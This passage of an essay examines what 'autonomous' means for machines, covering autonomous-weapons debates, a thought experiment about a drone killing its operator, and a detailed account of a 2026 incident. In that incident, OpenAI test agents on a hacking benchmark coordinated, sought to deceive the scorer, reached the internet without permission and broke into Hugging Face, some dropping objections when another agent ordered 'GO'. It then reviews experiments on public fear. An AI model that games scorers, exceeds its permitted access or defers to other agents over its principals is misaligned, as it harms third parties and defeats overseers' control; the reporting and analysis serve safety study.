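An autonomous weapon can also do exactly what its users want. In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers published an open letter through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of technology. They defined autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention, and gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and drones for which people make all the targeting decisions.

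The signatories expected such weapons to become cheap and easy to mass-produce, unlike nuclear bombs. They predicted that once one major power developed them, others would follow, and the weapons would soon reach the black market, terrorists and dictators. The letter listed assassinating people and killing a particular ethnic group among the tasks the weapons would suit. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

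Johnson and Verdicchio thought this letter was better grounded than the fear of uncontrollable AI because it concerned what people would do with the machines. Its signers included Musk and Hawking, whose other warnings Johnson and Verdicchio had found alarmist. The quadcopter can be frightening without having interests of its own, and a dictator would prefer it that way, since a soldier might refuse to fire on a crowd but the quadcopter would not.

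"Misuse" doesn't cover every case, though. The users of the drone that hits ten civilian trucks may be acting in good faith. The letter's prediction of an arms race doesn't depend on bad intentions either, because a government might build these weapons only out of fear that its rivals will. Johnson and Verdicchio's advice to look at the people still applies, but those people include careless officers and frightened governments as well as murderers.

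### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted them to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but they did not. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

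The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single country can block a measure. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened result to opposition from big arms producers. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged governments to respond to a call for negotiations that 163 states had made the month before in a UN General Assembly committee.

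The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A weapon could fall under either ban without having anything like a mind. A machine that met the old British definition might be among the first to be banned, because one feature in that definition was that the machine's individual actions might be unpredictable.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

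The best-known story about an autonomous weapon is about a drone that never existed. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's account of his talk, he described training a simulated drone to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone scored points for destroying them, but a human operator made the final decision and sometimes told it not to attack. The drone then killed the operator in the simulation because the operator was keeping it from its objective. When its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the tower that the operator used to communicate with it.

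The society published this under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, was already here. News outlets around the world picked it up at the beginning of June. Vice ran the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". Even as first told, the story involved no real death, but it seemed to report a result the Air Force had obtained.

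The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. On 2 June the society added a correction to its account, in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to," he said, because the outcome was already plausible.

The reasoning is the same as for Omohundro's chess robot, with an operator in place of an off-switch. "Goes rogue" instead suggests a soldier who has turned against his own side. Hamilton contributed to that picture by saying that the system "started realising" what the operator was doing to its score. Readers who saw the drone this way made the mistake that Johnson and Verdicchio describe. Those who worried about a badly chosen scoring rule avoided that mistake, but they too wrongly believed that the simulation had taken place.

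James Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, argues that media coverage that stresses AI's human-like qualities misleads people about what it can do. His article draws mostly on non-military research, and he admits that much of it is speculative. He also reports a theory that people are more likely to attribute human traits to a machine when they see it as a threat. If so, people may picture a drone with a will partly because they already fear it, which reverses the causation in *AI Anxiety*.

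Hamilton was too quick to say that nobody needed to run the experiment. A thought experiment can show that a drone would score more by killing its operator, but not that a drone in training would ever discover this. Somebody would first have to program the simulation so that a missile could destroy the operator and the tower. The drone would then have to hit one of them, perhaps by chance, often enough to learn that its score went up afterwards.

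Killing the operator would raise the drone's score only if the drone could attack without his approval. Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth a point, and the operator would forbid attacks on four of them. An obedient drone scores 6. Killing him raises its score to 10 if it may attack anything he hasn't forbidden, but lowers it to 0 if it needs his approval for each attack. In Hamilton's account the operator did approve attacks, so the story makes sense only if the drone could also fire without his approval. The US directive makes roughly this distinction between supervised autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, and the designers would have had to choose between them before the first simulated flight.

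## The attack by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026

In July 2026, three years after Colonel Hamilton's talk about a drone that never existed, real AI agents got around human controls in pursuit of a score. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were built on language models, and some worked for days without supervision.

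Someone who calls such an agent autonomous may mean that it can do a lot without help, or that it can act without anyone's approval. Researchers measure the two separately.

### What agents can do and what people let them do

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's ability by its "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert takes on tasks that the agent should complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours should succeed at half the tasks that take an expert four hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, which may be only minutes.

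A 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to how long anyone should leave an agent unsupervised. Suppose an agent's odds of success double each time the task's length is halved. If the odds are even at four hours, they are 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1 at one hour, so its 80 per cent horizon is one hour. It would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks that take an expert less than two and a half minutes.

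METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a 50 per cent horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warned that the results depend more on analytical choices as models approach the limits of METR's tasks. By May an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks all involve software, so an agent's horizon for other work may be quite different.

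K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed a scale for the other kind of autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). It has five levels, named after the role left to the user:

- An *operator* directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent.
- A *consultant* gives advice when the agent, which leads, asks for it.
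- An *approver* only has to consent to certain steps, such as risky ones.
- An *observer* can watch the agent and stop it, but does nothing else.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as something its designers decide, separate from its ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy on this scale if it must ask before every step. This fits Johnson and Verdicchio's view that people decide how much to hand over.

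Users also decide how much autonomy an agent has. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent let it work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many of them seem to have moved from approving actions to watching the agent work. In OpenAI's tests, nobody was watching the agents for much of the time.

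### From a request for help to a break-in

OpenAI and three outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) summarises the company's own findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the outside report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing.

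The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, no other method would count. But its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way, and before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

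| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents causes an outage, and the security team's repairs happen to erase their messages |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its tests with tens of thousands of agents, and a new message board begins with a request for help |
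| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login details that somebody had left exposed on the internet |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 12 July | The main coordinating agents stop running, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it publicly discloses its involvement |

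OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues attribute roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved to an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The agents divided up the work, and a few handed out assignments.

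OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. The agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests.

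### What the attack was for

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into the programs. But some had read the paper describing the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had found the flags. They then looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

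They had an AI model examine the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It judged that about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in the solutions or records. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from their side and concluded that the attackers seemed to be after solutions. OpenAI also emphasises the search for answers online.

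The outside investigators' interpretation is probably better, because they could see what the agents wrote while working. But the two aims overlapped, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it was one of the models involved. They warn that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about.

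OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found its flag. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The company locked away the research model, delayed its largest planned training run, and began requiring automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning during tests that involve tools. It also began rewarding models in training for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

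These measures didn't end the problem. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging inadequate testing and safeguards and at least 80 cyber incidents, not all of them necessarily successful attacks. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint describes an agent reaching an outside chatbot on 20 September, during a training run that continued for two hours after OpenAI's systems had detected it. No court had tested these allegations when the suit began.

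### An agent that took orders from other agents

The agents met the engineers' definition of autonomy. Nobody intervened while they worked, they responded to what they found, and OpenAI didn't foresee where this would lead. They also strayed further from their task than AlphaGo did, whose strangest move was still an attempt to win at Go. Some agents stopped working on their own tests and took up projects that other agents had proposed. They therefore came fairly close to meeting the ISO/IEC definition, which requires a system to be able to change its goal, although most of the new projects still served the aim of passing the test.

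The agents were much further from autonomy in Kant's sense. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, wrote that its instructions didn't cover this, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent went ahead. A person who gave up an objection that easily would be following someone else's law rather than their own.

The agents' written reasoning is the part of their behaviour that looks most like choice. They compared options, recorded objections and sometimes acted on those objections. One agent described the activity at Hugging Face as malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulation. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board before the attack joined in, and many of the agents had noted that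 the attack was outside their task. One wrote "We should continue", reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

These agents could state a rule and then break it, but that doesn't show that they recognised the rule's authority, which a Kantian would require. Their written reasoning may also be an unreliable guide to what produced their behaviour.

The agents provide mixed evidence for Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals. They collected login details and access they had no immediate use for, as he would expect. But several agents ended their own runs early, or risked ruining their tests, to get information for the others. An agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by stopping, so Omohundro's argument can explain some of this. It can't easily explain why agents helped others when doing so did nothing for their own scores. OpenAI attributes this to having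 trained its models to work in groups on some tasks, a habit it says spread to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

### Following the humans at OpenAI

Johnson and Verdicchio's advice to look at the people is useful here. People at OpenAI chose a hacking test and ran it without some of the safeguards on the public versions of their models. They launched tens of thousands of agents at once, let some of them work for days, and gave many of them tasks that couldn't be done as instructed. These tasks mattered a great deal. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

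OpenAI also left its automated monitoring of reasoning switched off for these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In later experiments, running the agents with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses reduced their tendency to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A large test would still not be safe, because if the rate fell from one agent in ten to one in a thousand, about 20 agents in a test of 20,000 would still compromise the infrastructure.

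Many of the decisions had a reasonable purpose. OpenAI tests models with fewer safeguards to find out what they can do, and the security team repaired the fault it knew about in early July. But the leaders responsible for the repair didn't realise what the messages between agents meant, although another team had seen signs of them in May. The incident supports Johnson and Verdicchio's warning about negligence, but it also shows that people can lose control even when they are present throughout.

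Their account is less helpful about where the behaviour came from. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to search for hidden files or probe the limits of the test. During one of the training runs used to produce the research model, such attempts became more frequent, and training then reinforced them because they earned rewards. People had chosen what to reward, so in Samuel's terms they put the behaviour in, but they did so unknowingly, and nobody could have found it by reading the program.

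They might have expected something like this. Engineers call it reward hacking when a program gets a high score in a way its makers didn't intend. In an example from OpenAI about ten years ago, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. So cheating was foreseeable, as a collision was in the robot dog case. An attack on another company was harder to foresee, though it became easier after agents reached the internet without permission in May.

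The comparison with the vacuum cleaner also fails because an agent with general software tools has few physical limits. Only other software separated OpenAI's agents from the internet, and the test measured their skill at finding weaknesses in software. The better they were at the task, the less OpenAI could rely on that software to contain them. Unlike AlphaGo's makers, who knew which moves were possible, OpenAI's staff relied on a mistaken belief about what their agents could reach.

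### "Rogue", "escaped" and "accidental"

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called the attack a "rogue AI incident". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described models "breaking out" of their testing environments, and MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that they had "escaped" one.

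The agents escaped in the sense engineers use, meaning that they got past the limits on what they could affect. According to the reports, OpenAI was still running the agents, which sent commands to other people's computers. "Escaped" can also suggest a prisoner who wants to be free and is now somewhere else, but the reports don't describe the models moving to other computers. "Rogue" is more misleading, because it suggests that the agents had turned against OpenAI, when most of them were trying to pass OpenAI's test.

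The programmer Simon Willison used a milder word, "accidental", in the title of *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). He was right that nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, but the word fits the company better than it fits the agents, which spent days on the attack and wrote down that it was unauthorised.

OpenAI's description of the incident changed over time. The title of its first announcement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), doesn't mention an attacker. On a later page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first saw the incident mainly as a security problem and came to see it as models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. "Misaligned", which means at odds with what people wanted from the models, is a better word than "rogue"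 because it doesn't suggest a rebellion.

The technical reports aren't consistently more sober than the newspapers, however, and they contain more language that could suggest a gang of conspirators than the headlines do. OpenAI writes that agents "set their sights on" its networks and that one "forgot its initial qualms". The outside investigators write of the agents' excitement and altruism.

Critics worry that this language helps companies avoid blame. Rehak argues that the results of AI systems come mainly from design decisions, including errors, and that treating the systems as independent agents diverts attention from the organisations behind them. Emily Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists four ways computers obscure accountability, taken from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum: many people contribute to a system, software licences deny liability, everyone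 accepts bugs as normal, and people blame the computer. The first describes the missed warnings at OpenAI well. But the press mostly held the company responsible. Axios put OpenAI's failure in its headline, and the article with "rogue AI agents" in its title was about a lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Whether the agents had motives

When one agent found the message board, it wrote "OH MY GOD!" This is easy to take as a sign of feeling because, as the linguist Bender explains, people automatically make sense of language by imagining what its author meant, even when a program produced the words. A model trained on human writing will often produce what an excited person would write, whether or not anything in it resembles excitement.

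Readers attribute good motives to the agents as well as bad. One reader, commenting on a copy of the outside report posted on the forum LessWrong, asked for the name of the agent that had refused to take part, so that people could honour and remember "virtuous agents".

In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, warned against this habit in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on whether AI systems scheme, or secretly pursue their own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers had reported that a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences in sign language, but recordings later suggested that he was mostly copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues found that researchers studying AI scheming had similarly attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory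 of what they were looking for.

Some of this criticism applies to the reports on the attack. The most striking quotations come from a few agents, and an AI model selected many of them from records too long for people to read. No quotation can show that an agent cared about its peers. But the break-in doesn't depend on interpretation, since Hugging Face recorded it before knowing whose agents were responsible. People agree about what the agents did and disagree about how to describe its cause, whereas the dispute over Nim was about whether he had done anything remarkable at all.

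Describing the agents in terms of goals can also be useful without implying that they have feelings, as Dennett argued about chess programs. If the agents were looking for information about the scorer, they should have lost interest in Hugging Face when they didn't find any, whereas agents that wanted to harm Hugging Face would have had no reason to stop. One of the main coordinating agents did seem to lose interest after others found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

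OpenAI said early on that the models had no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". These are also claims about motives, so Summerfield's warning applies to them. A heading in the Fortune article suggested that the AI hadn't known it was hacking. The outside report, published four weeks later, undermines this by quoting agents who wrote that they had permission to attack only the test's own server.

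The agents acted without malice, but Hugging Face's staff still had to deal with the intrusion. A reader of a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested that the system tries very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator are useful ways to do that. Someone who accepts this explanation can still fear what the agents will do next without confusing the two meanings of autonomy.

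One of the outside investigators, who wrote the post, called the attack a "major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in November that the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe was close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). As Exame points out, his estimate is a personal judgement, and studying failures like this one doesn't produce a probability of catastrophe.

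The cause of the behaviour matters for preventing it. If the agents attacked Hugging Face only because their tasks were impossible, OpenAI could solve much of the problem by checking its tests and letting agents give up. If training made them generally inclined to seek access and work together, similar behaviour should appear on other tasks. The messages that agents exchanged during training in May and June are some evidence for the second explanation. The outside investigators couldn't pursue this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

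## Experiments on how people react to machines called autonomous

Johnson and Verdicchio claimed that the word "autonomous" makes people imagine a machine with a will of its own and fear it, but they had no data. Headlines about "rogue" AI agents don't show what readers come to believe, but psychologists can test the claim by describing a machine as autonomous to some people and not to others. If they assign the descriptions at random, they can attribute a large enough difference in answers to the description.

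The meaning of such a difference depends on what participants were told about the machine. People who become more afraid after learning only that it works without human control have not necessarily confused machine autonomy with human autonomy. If they also start to attribute feelings or free will to it that nobody mentioned, they have confused the two in some way, though the confusion may not be what frightens them. If they were told that the machine has a will, those who believe it does are simply accepting the experimenters' description.

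### Robots that could disregard commands

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck reported the first test in *Can we control it?* (2017), published in the same year as *AI Anxiety*. They showed people in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. They then measured two kinds of perceived threat: "realistic" threats to jobs, resources or safety, and "identity" threats to human distinctiveness.

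Participants who saw the supposedly autonomous robots rated robots in general as more threatening in both ways. They also had a more negative attitude to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. A statistical analysis suggested that both kinds of threat helped to explain the opposition, and that the realistic kind often explained more of it. (Such an analysis can't establish which came first, since people who already dislike robots may rate them as more threatening for that reason.)

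This supports part of Johnson and Verdicchio's claim, because presenting robots as autonomous did make people warier of them. But these participants learned that the robots could disregard commands, which is alarming whatever the reason. A robot might disregard a command because its program prioritizes avoiding obstacles, or because it has decided that it would rather not obey. Either explanation could raise the perceived threat, but only someone who imagined the second would be making the mistake that Johnson and Verdicchio describe.

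### An assistant named Corion

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate autonomy from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. They began with three pilot studies of 374 American adults in total. In the first, 124 people explained what the two words meant to them, and associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control. In the second, 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each, which for autonomy included free will, making one's own choices and changing one's goals. The third tested descriptions of a machine on 150 people.

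The second pilot is good evidence for one step in Johnson and Verdicchio's argument, that ordinary people count free will as part of autonomy. It doesn't show that they attribute free will to every machine that engineers call autonomous, because people can use a label without taking it literally, as they do with "smartphone".

The four main experiments had 2,702 participants, also American adults. They read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. The descriptions came in matched pairs, each with seven statements and a short story about a cool breeze:

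| Description | Sample statement | What happens when the breeze cools the room |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | "can turn themselves on at any time" | Corion turns on, gives up its calculations and reads about wind and heat instead |
| Not autonomous | "cannot turn themselves on ever" | Corion stays off until it has a new calculation to do |
| Sentient | "has unlimited sensing capacities" | Corion feels intense pleasure and stays contented for a long time |
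| Not sentient | "does not have moods or emotions" | Corion feels nothing |

The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth used all four combinations of the two, and the fourth left out the explicit labels. Participants rated Corion's ability to do things like decide its own goals or feel pain from 0 to 100. They also rated statements about AI in general from 1 to 7, such as that robots and AIs may harm future generations.

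Pauketat and colleagues give many of their results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers (the standard deviation). If *d* is 0.28, and the answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group will outscore a random member of the lower group about 58 times in 100. With no effect it would be 50 times. They report the third and fourth experiments mainly through a different statistic, *F*, which converts approximately by the formula

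*d* ≈ 2√(*F* / degrees of freedom)

For autonomy and perceived harm in the third experiment, this gives 2√(10.44 / 737), or about 0.24.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm | Effect of autonomy on perceived sentience | Effect of sentience on perceived autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested | 1.30 | Not tested |
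| 2 | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 | Not tested | 1.64 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | None detected | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | None detected | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Participants clearly noticed the difference between the descriptions. In the first experiment, they rated the autonomous Corion's autonomy at 75 on average and the other Corion's at 12. But the effect on perceived harm was small, about half a point on the seven-point scale, and smaller in the largest experiment. Autonomy had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced forms of AI in any of the three experiments that tested it. Złotowski and colleagues did find that autonomy increased opposition to robotics research, perhaps because their robots could disobey.

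Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy raised perceived threat more than sentience did. Their third and fourth experiments support this, but in the second, which tested the two separately, sentience had a slightly larger effect. They suggest that people in that experiment assumed a machine with feelings must also be autonomous, and found that threatening. The last column of the table fits this explanation, since sentience consistently raised perceived autonomy more than autonomy raised perceived sentience.

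Sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy across all the reactions measured, with a *d* of 0.90 compared with 0.70. These averages are a poor measure of the effects on fear, because they include the much larger effects on how much of a mind people thought Corion had.

### Did confusion make Corion frightening?

In the story, the autonomous Corion "decided to change their goal", which goes well beyond working without human intervention. It comes close to the ISO/IEC definition of autonomy and more or less describes the machine that Johnson and Verdicchio think people wrongly imagine. Participants who thought Corion could decide its own goals were not confused, because they had just read that it did.

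The first experiment's description of the autonomous Corion didn't mention pain or pleasure, but people rated its sentience about 30 points higher than that of the other Corion. They had no basis for inferring feelings from independence, and the fact that they did so is the clearest sign in these experiments of the sort of confusion that Johnson and Verdicchio suspected.

The belief that Corion had feelings probably didn't cause much of the fear. In the third and fourth experiments, every participant read either that Corion had feelings or that it didn't. Saying that it had feelings made no detectable difference to perceived harm, while calling it autonomous still raised perceived harm. The effect of autonomy also didn't clearly depend on whether Corion had feelings. This evidence is fairly weak, because among participants who read that Corion felt nothing, the effect of autonomy narrowly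 missed statistical significance in the third experiment and was not significant in the fourth.

The experiments also roughly test whether the word "autonomous" itself raises perceived harm. The effect of autonomy on perceived harm was about half as large without the labels, as one would expect if the word accounted for some of it. However, the two experiments used different people at different times, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The effect didn't disappear without the label, so a description of what the machine does can apparently raise perceived harm by itself.

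Two features of the design may have kept the effect small. The questions about harm concerned AI in general, and someone might be nervous about Corion without changing her mind about other machines. Participants had also just read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* cites evidence that people feel more empathy for a robot after seeing it come to harm, so a mistreated office assistant may be a poor choice of machine for a study of fear.

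### How much mind people see in real machines

People seem to judge real machines much less generously than Corion, which doesn't exist. An earlier study, summarised in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), had people rate various robots and living things for agency (capacities such as self-control) and experience (the capacity to feel). The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, came last among the machines for experience. People credited every machine, including the human-like robots Sophia and Atlas, with less agency than a frog, so most of them very probably did not believe that the Roomba was weighing its interests.

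People may also make nearly the opposite of the mistake described in *AI Anxiety*, refusing to credit a machine with a mind even when they have been given good reason to. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine robots that looked and thought exactly like humans. In interviews, many still insisted that such robots would lack consciousness, a soul or empathy, often because the robots weren't living organisms.

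When De Freitas and colleagues described the robots as capable of consciousness in another study, people felt more comfortable with them but still had concerns about human distinctiveness. This counts against the last step of Johnson and Verdicchio's argument, that thinking a machine has a mind leads to fear. The setting probably matters a good deal, however. The studies mostly presented the robots as employees in shops and similar places, and people may welcome a conscious receptionist more than a conscious drone. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* also notes that sophisticated mental abilities can make a robot less likeable, which researchers call the "uncanny valley of mind".

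### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out how much of the fear comes from confusion, researchers would have to vary the machine's independence, the word "autonomous" and the belief in a will separately. Suppose they assign people at random to read one of four descriptions of a delivery robot, and then ask how afraid of it they would be, from 1 to 7. The averages below are invented:

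| Group | Description | Average fear |
|---|---|---|
| A | A person approves each route before the robot sets off | 3.0 |
| B | The robot's program selects each route, and nobody approves it | 3.4 |
| C | As in B, but the text calls the robot autonomous | 3.7 |
| D | As in C, and the text adds that the robot has no wishes or feelings | 3.5 |

The rise of 0.4 from A to B would come from the loss of supervision, and people could feel it without being confused. The further 0.3 in group C would come from the word "autonomous". If the added sentence in D removed 0.2 of that, belief in wishes or feelings would account for about two-sevenths of the total rise of 0.7. If Johnson and Verdicchio's explanation is right, B will be close to A, C will be much higher, and D will drop most of the way back. If most of the rise came between A and B and remained in D, their explanation would be wrong about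 this robot.

The added sentence shouldn't promise that the robot will behave well, because that would also calm people who hadn't confused machine autonomy with human autonomy. A fifth group should read an equally soothing but irrelevant sentence, perhaps about the robot's quiet motor, to test whether any reassuring remark lowers fear. The researchers should also ask participants whether the robot wants anything and whether it could refuse an order, to check whether the descriptions changed those beliefs.

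All the groups should see the same picture of the robot, because a difference in looks could be mistaken for an effect of the word "autonomous". Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues studied how a robot's human-like appearance and perceived ability together affect how threatening people find it.

The experiment would also have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, it would need roughly 16/*d*² people in each group. That is about 200 per group for an effect of 0.28 and about 1,300 for an effect of 0.11. The first Corion experiment had fewer than 130 in each group.

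### What people say they fear

Surveys can show whether a fear depends on the idea of a machine with a will, though not what causes the fear. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,000 American adults in August 2025, 71 per cent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 per cent were concerned that people would use it to stir up political chaos. Neither concern requires a machine with a will, because the first is about what employers will do with AI and the second is about what political troublemakers will do with it. These respondents were already looking at the humans, as Johnson and Verdicchio advise.

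Fears about losing control are harder to classify. The questionnaire in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes several, which the table sorts along with fears from other sources:

| Fear | Does it need a machine with a will? |
|---|---|
| AI will take people's jobs | No |
| People will use AI to cause political chaos | No |
| People will rely on AI too much for important decisions | No |
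| AI will act in ways that nobody fully understands | No |
| Future AI will develop in harmful ways that people can't control | No, though some people may picture one |
| AI will cause human extinction | No, though some people may picture one |
| AI will "use people instead of helping them" | Probably |
| AI will become conscious | It needs a mind, but not necessarily a will |

Pauketat and colleagues cite a survey in which 48 per cent of American adults agreed in 2023 that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. They may have pictured a machine that hates people, a badly chosen goal like that of Omohundro's chess robot, or a war that people fight with AI, so their agreement alone doesn't show that they were confused. The same survey series found in 2021 that 51 per cent thought AI might harm them personally, while 69 per cent thought it might harm people in the United States.

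The wording of a questionnaire can also leave out the people who build and run a machine. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* instructs respondents that, in its questions about control, "AI system" means the behaviour of the system alone, not the intentions or decisions of its developers and operators. This makes the answers easier to interpret, but it asks respondents to adopt something like sociotechnical blindness while they answer. A person whose real worry is a careless company cannot record it in that part of the questionnaire. But another part asks respondents to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for a harm, such as a wrong answer in a student's homework.

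People reveal more when they write in their own words. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) examines posts by chatbot users, some of whom were afraid of losing control or of human extinction. One was "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussions of AI risk and hearing about systems far better than humans. That fear came from experts' arguments and was about ability, so the word "autonomous" may have played no part in it. Another user thought that if a system's instinct was to "catalog my weaknesses", more powerful systems might use people instead of helping them. An "instinct" to exploit people sounds much more like the independent interests that Johnson and Verdicchio had in mind. But a program can collect and act on information about someone's weaknesses without having an instinct, and its owner may profit from this.

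These posts can't show how common each kind of fear is, because people who are terrified are more likely to write about it than people who aren't.

### Drivers who trust the name too much

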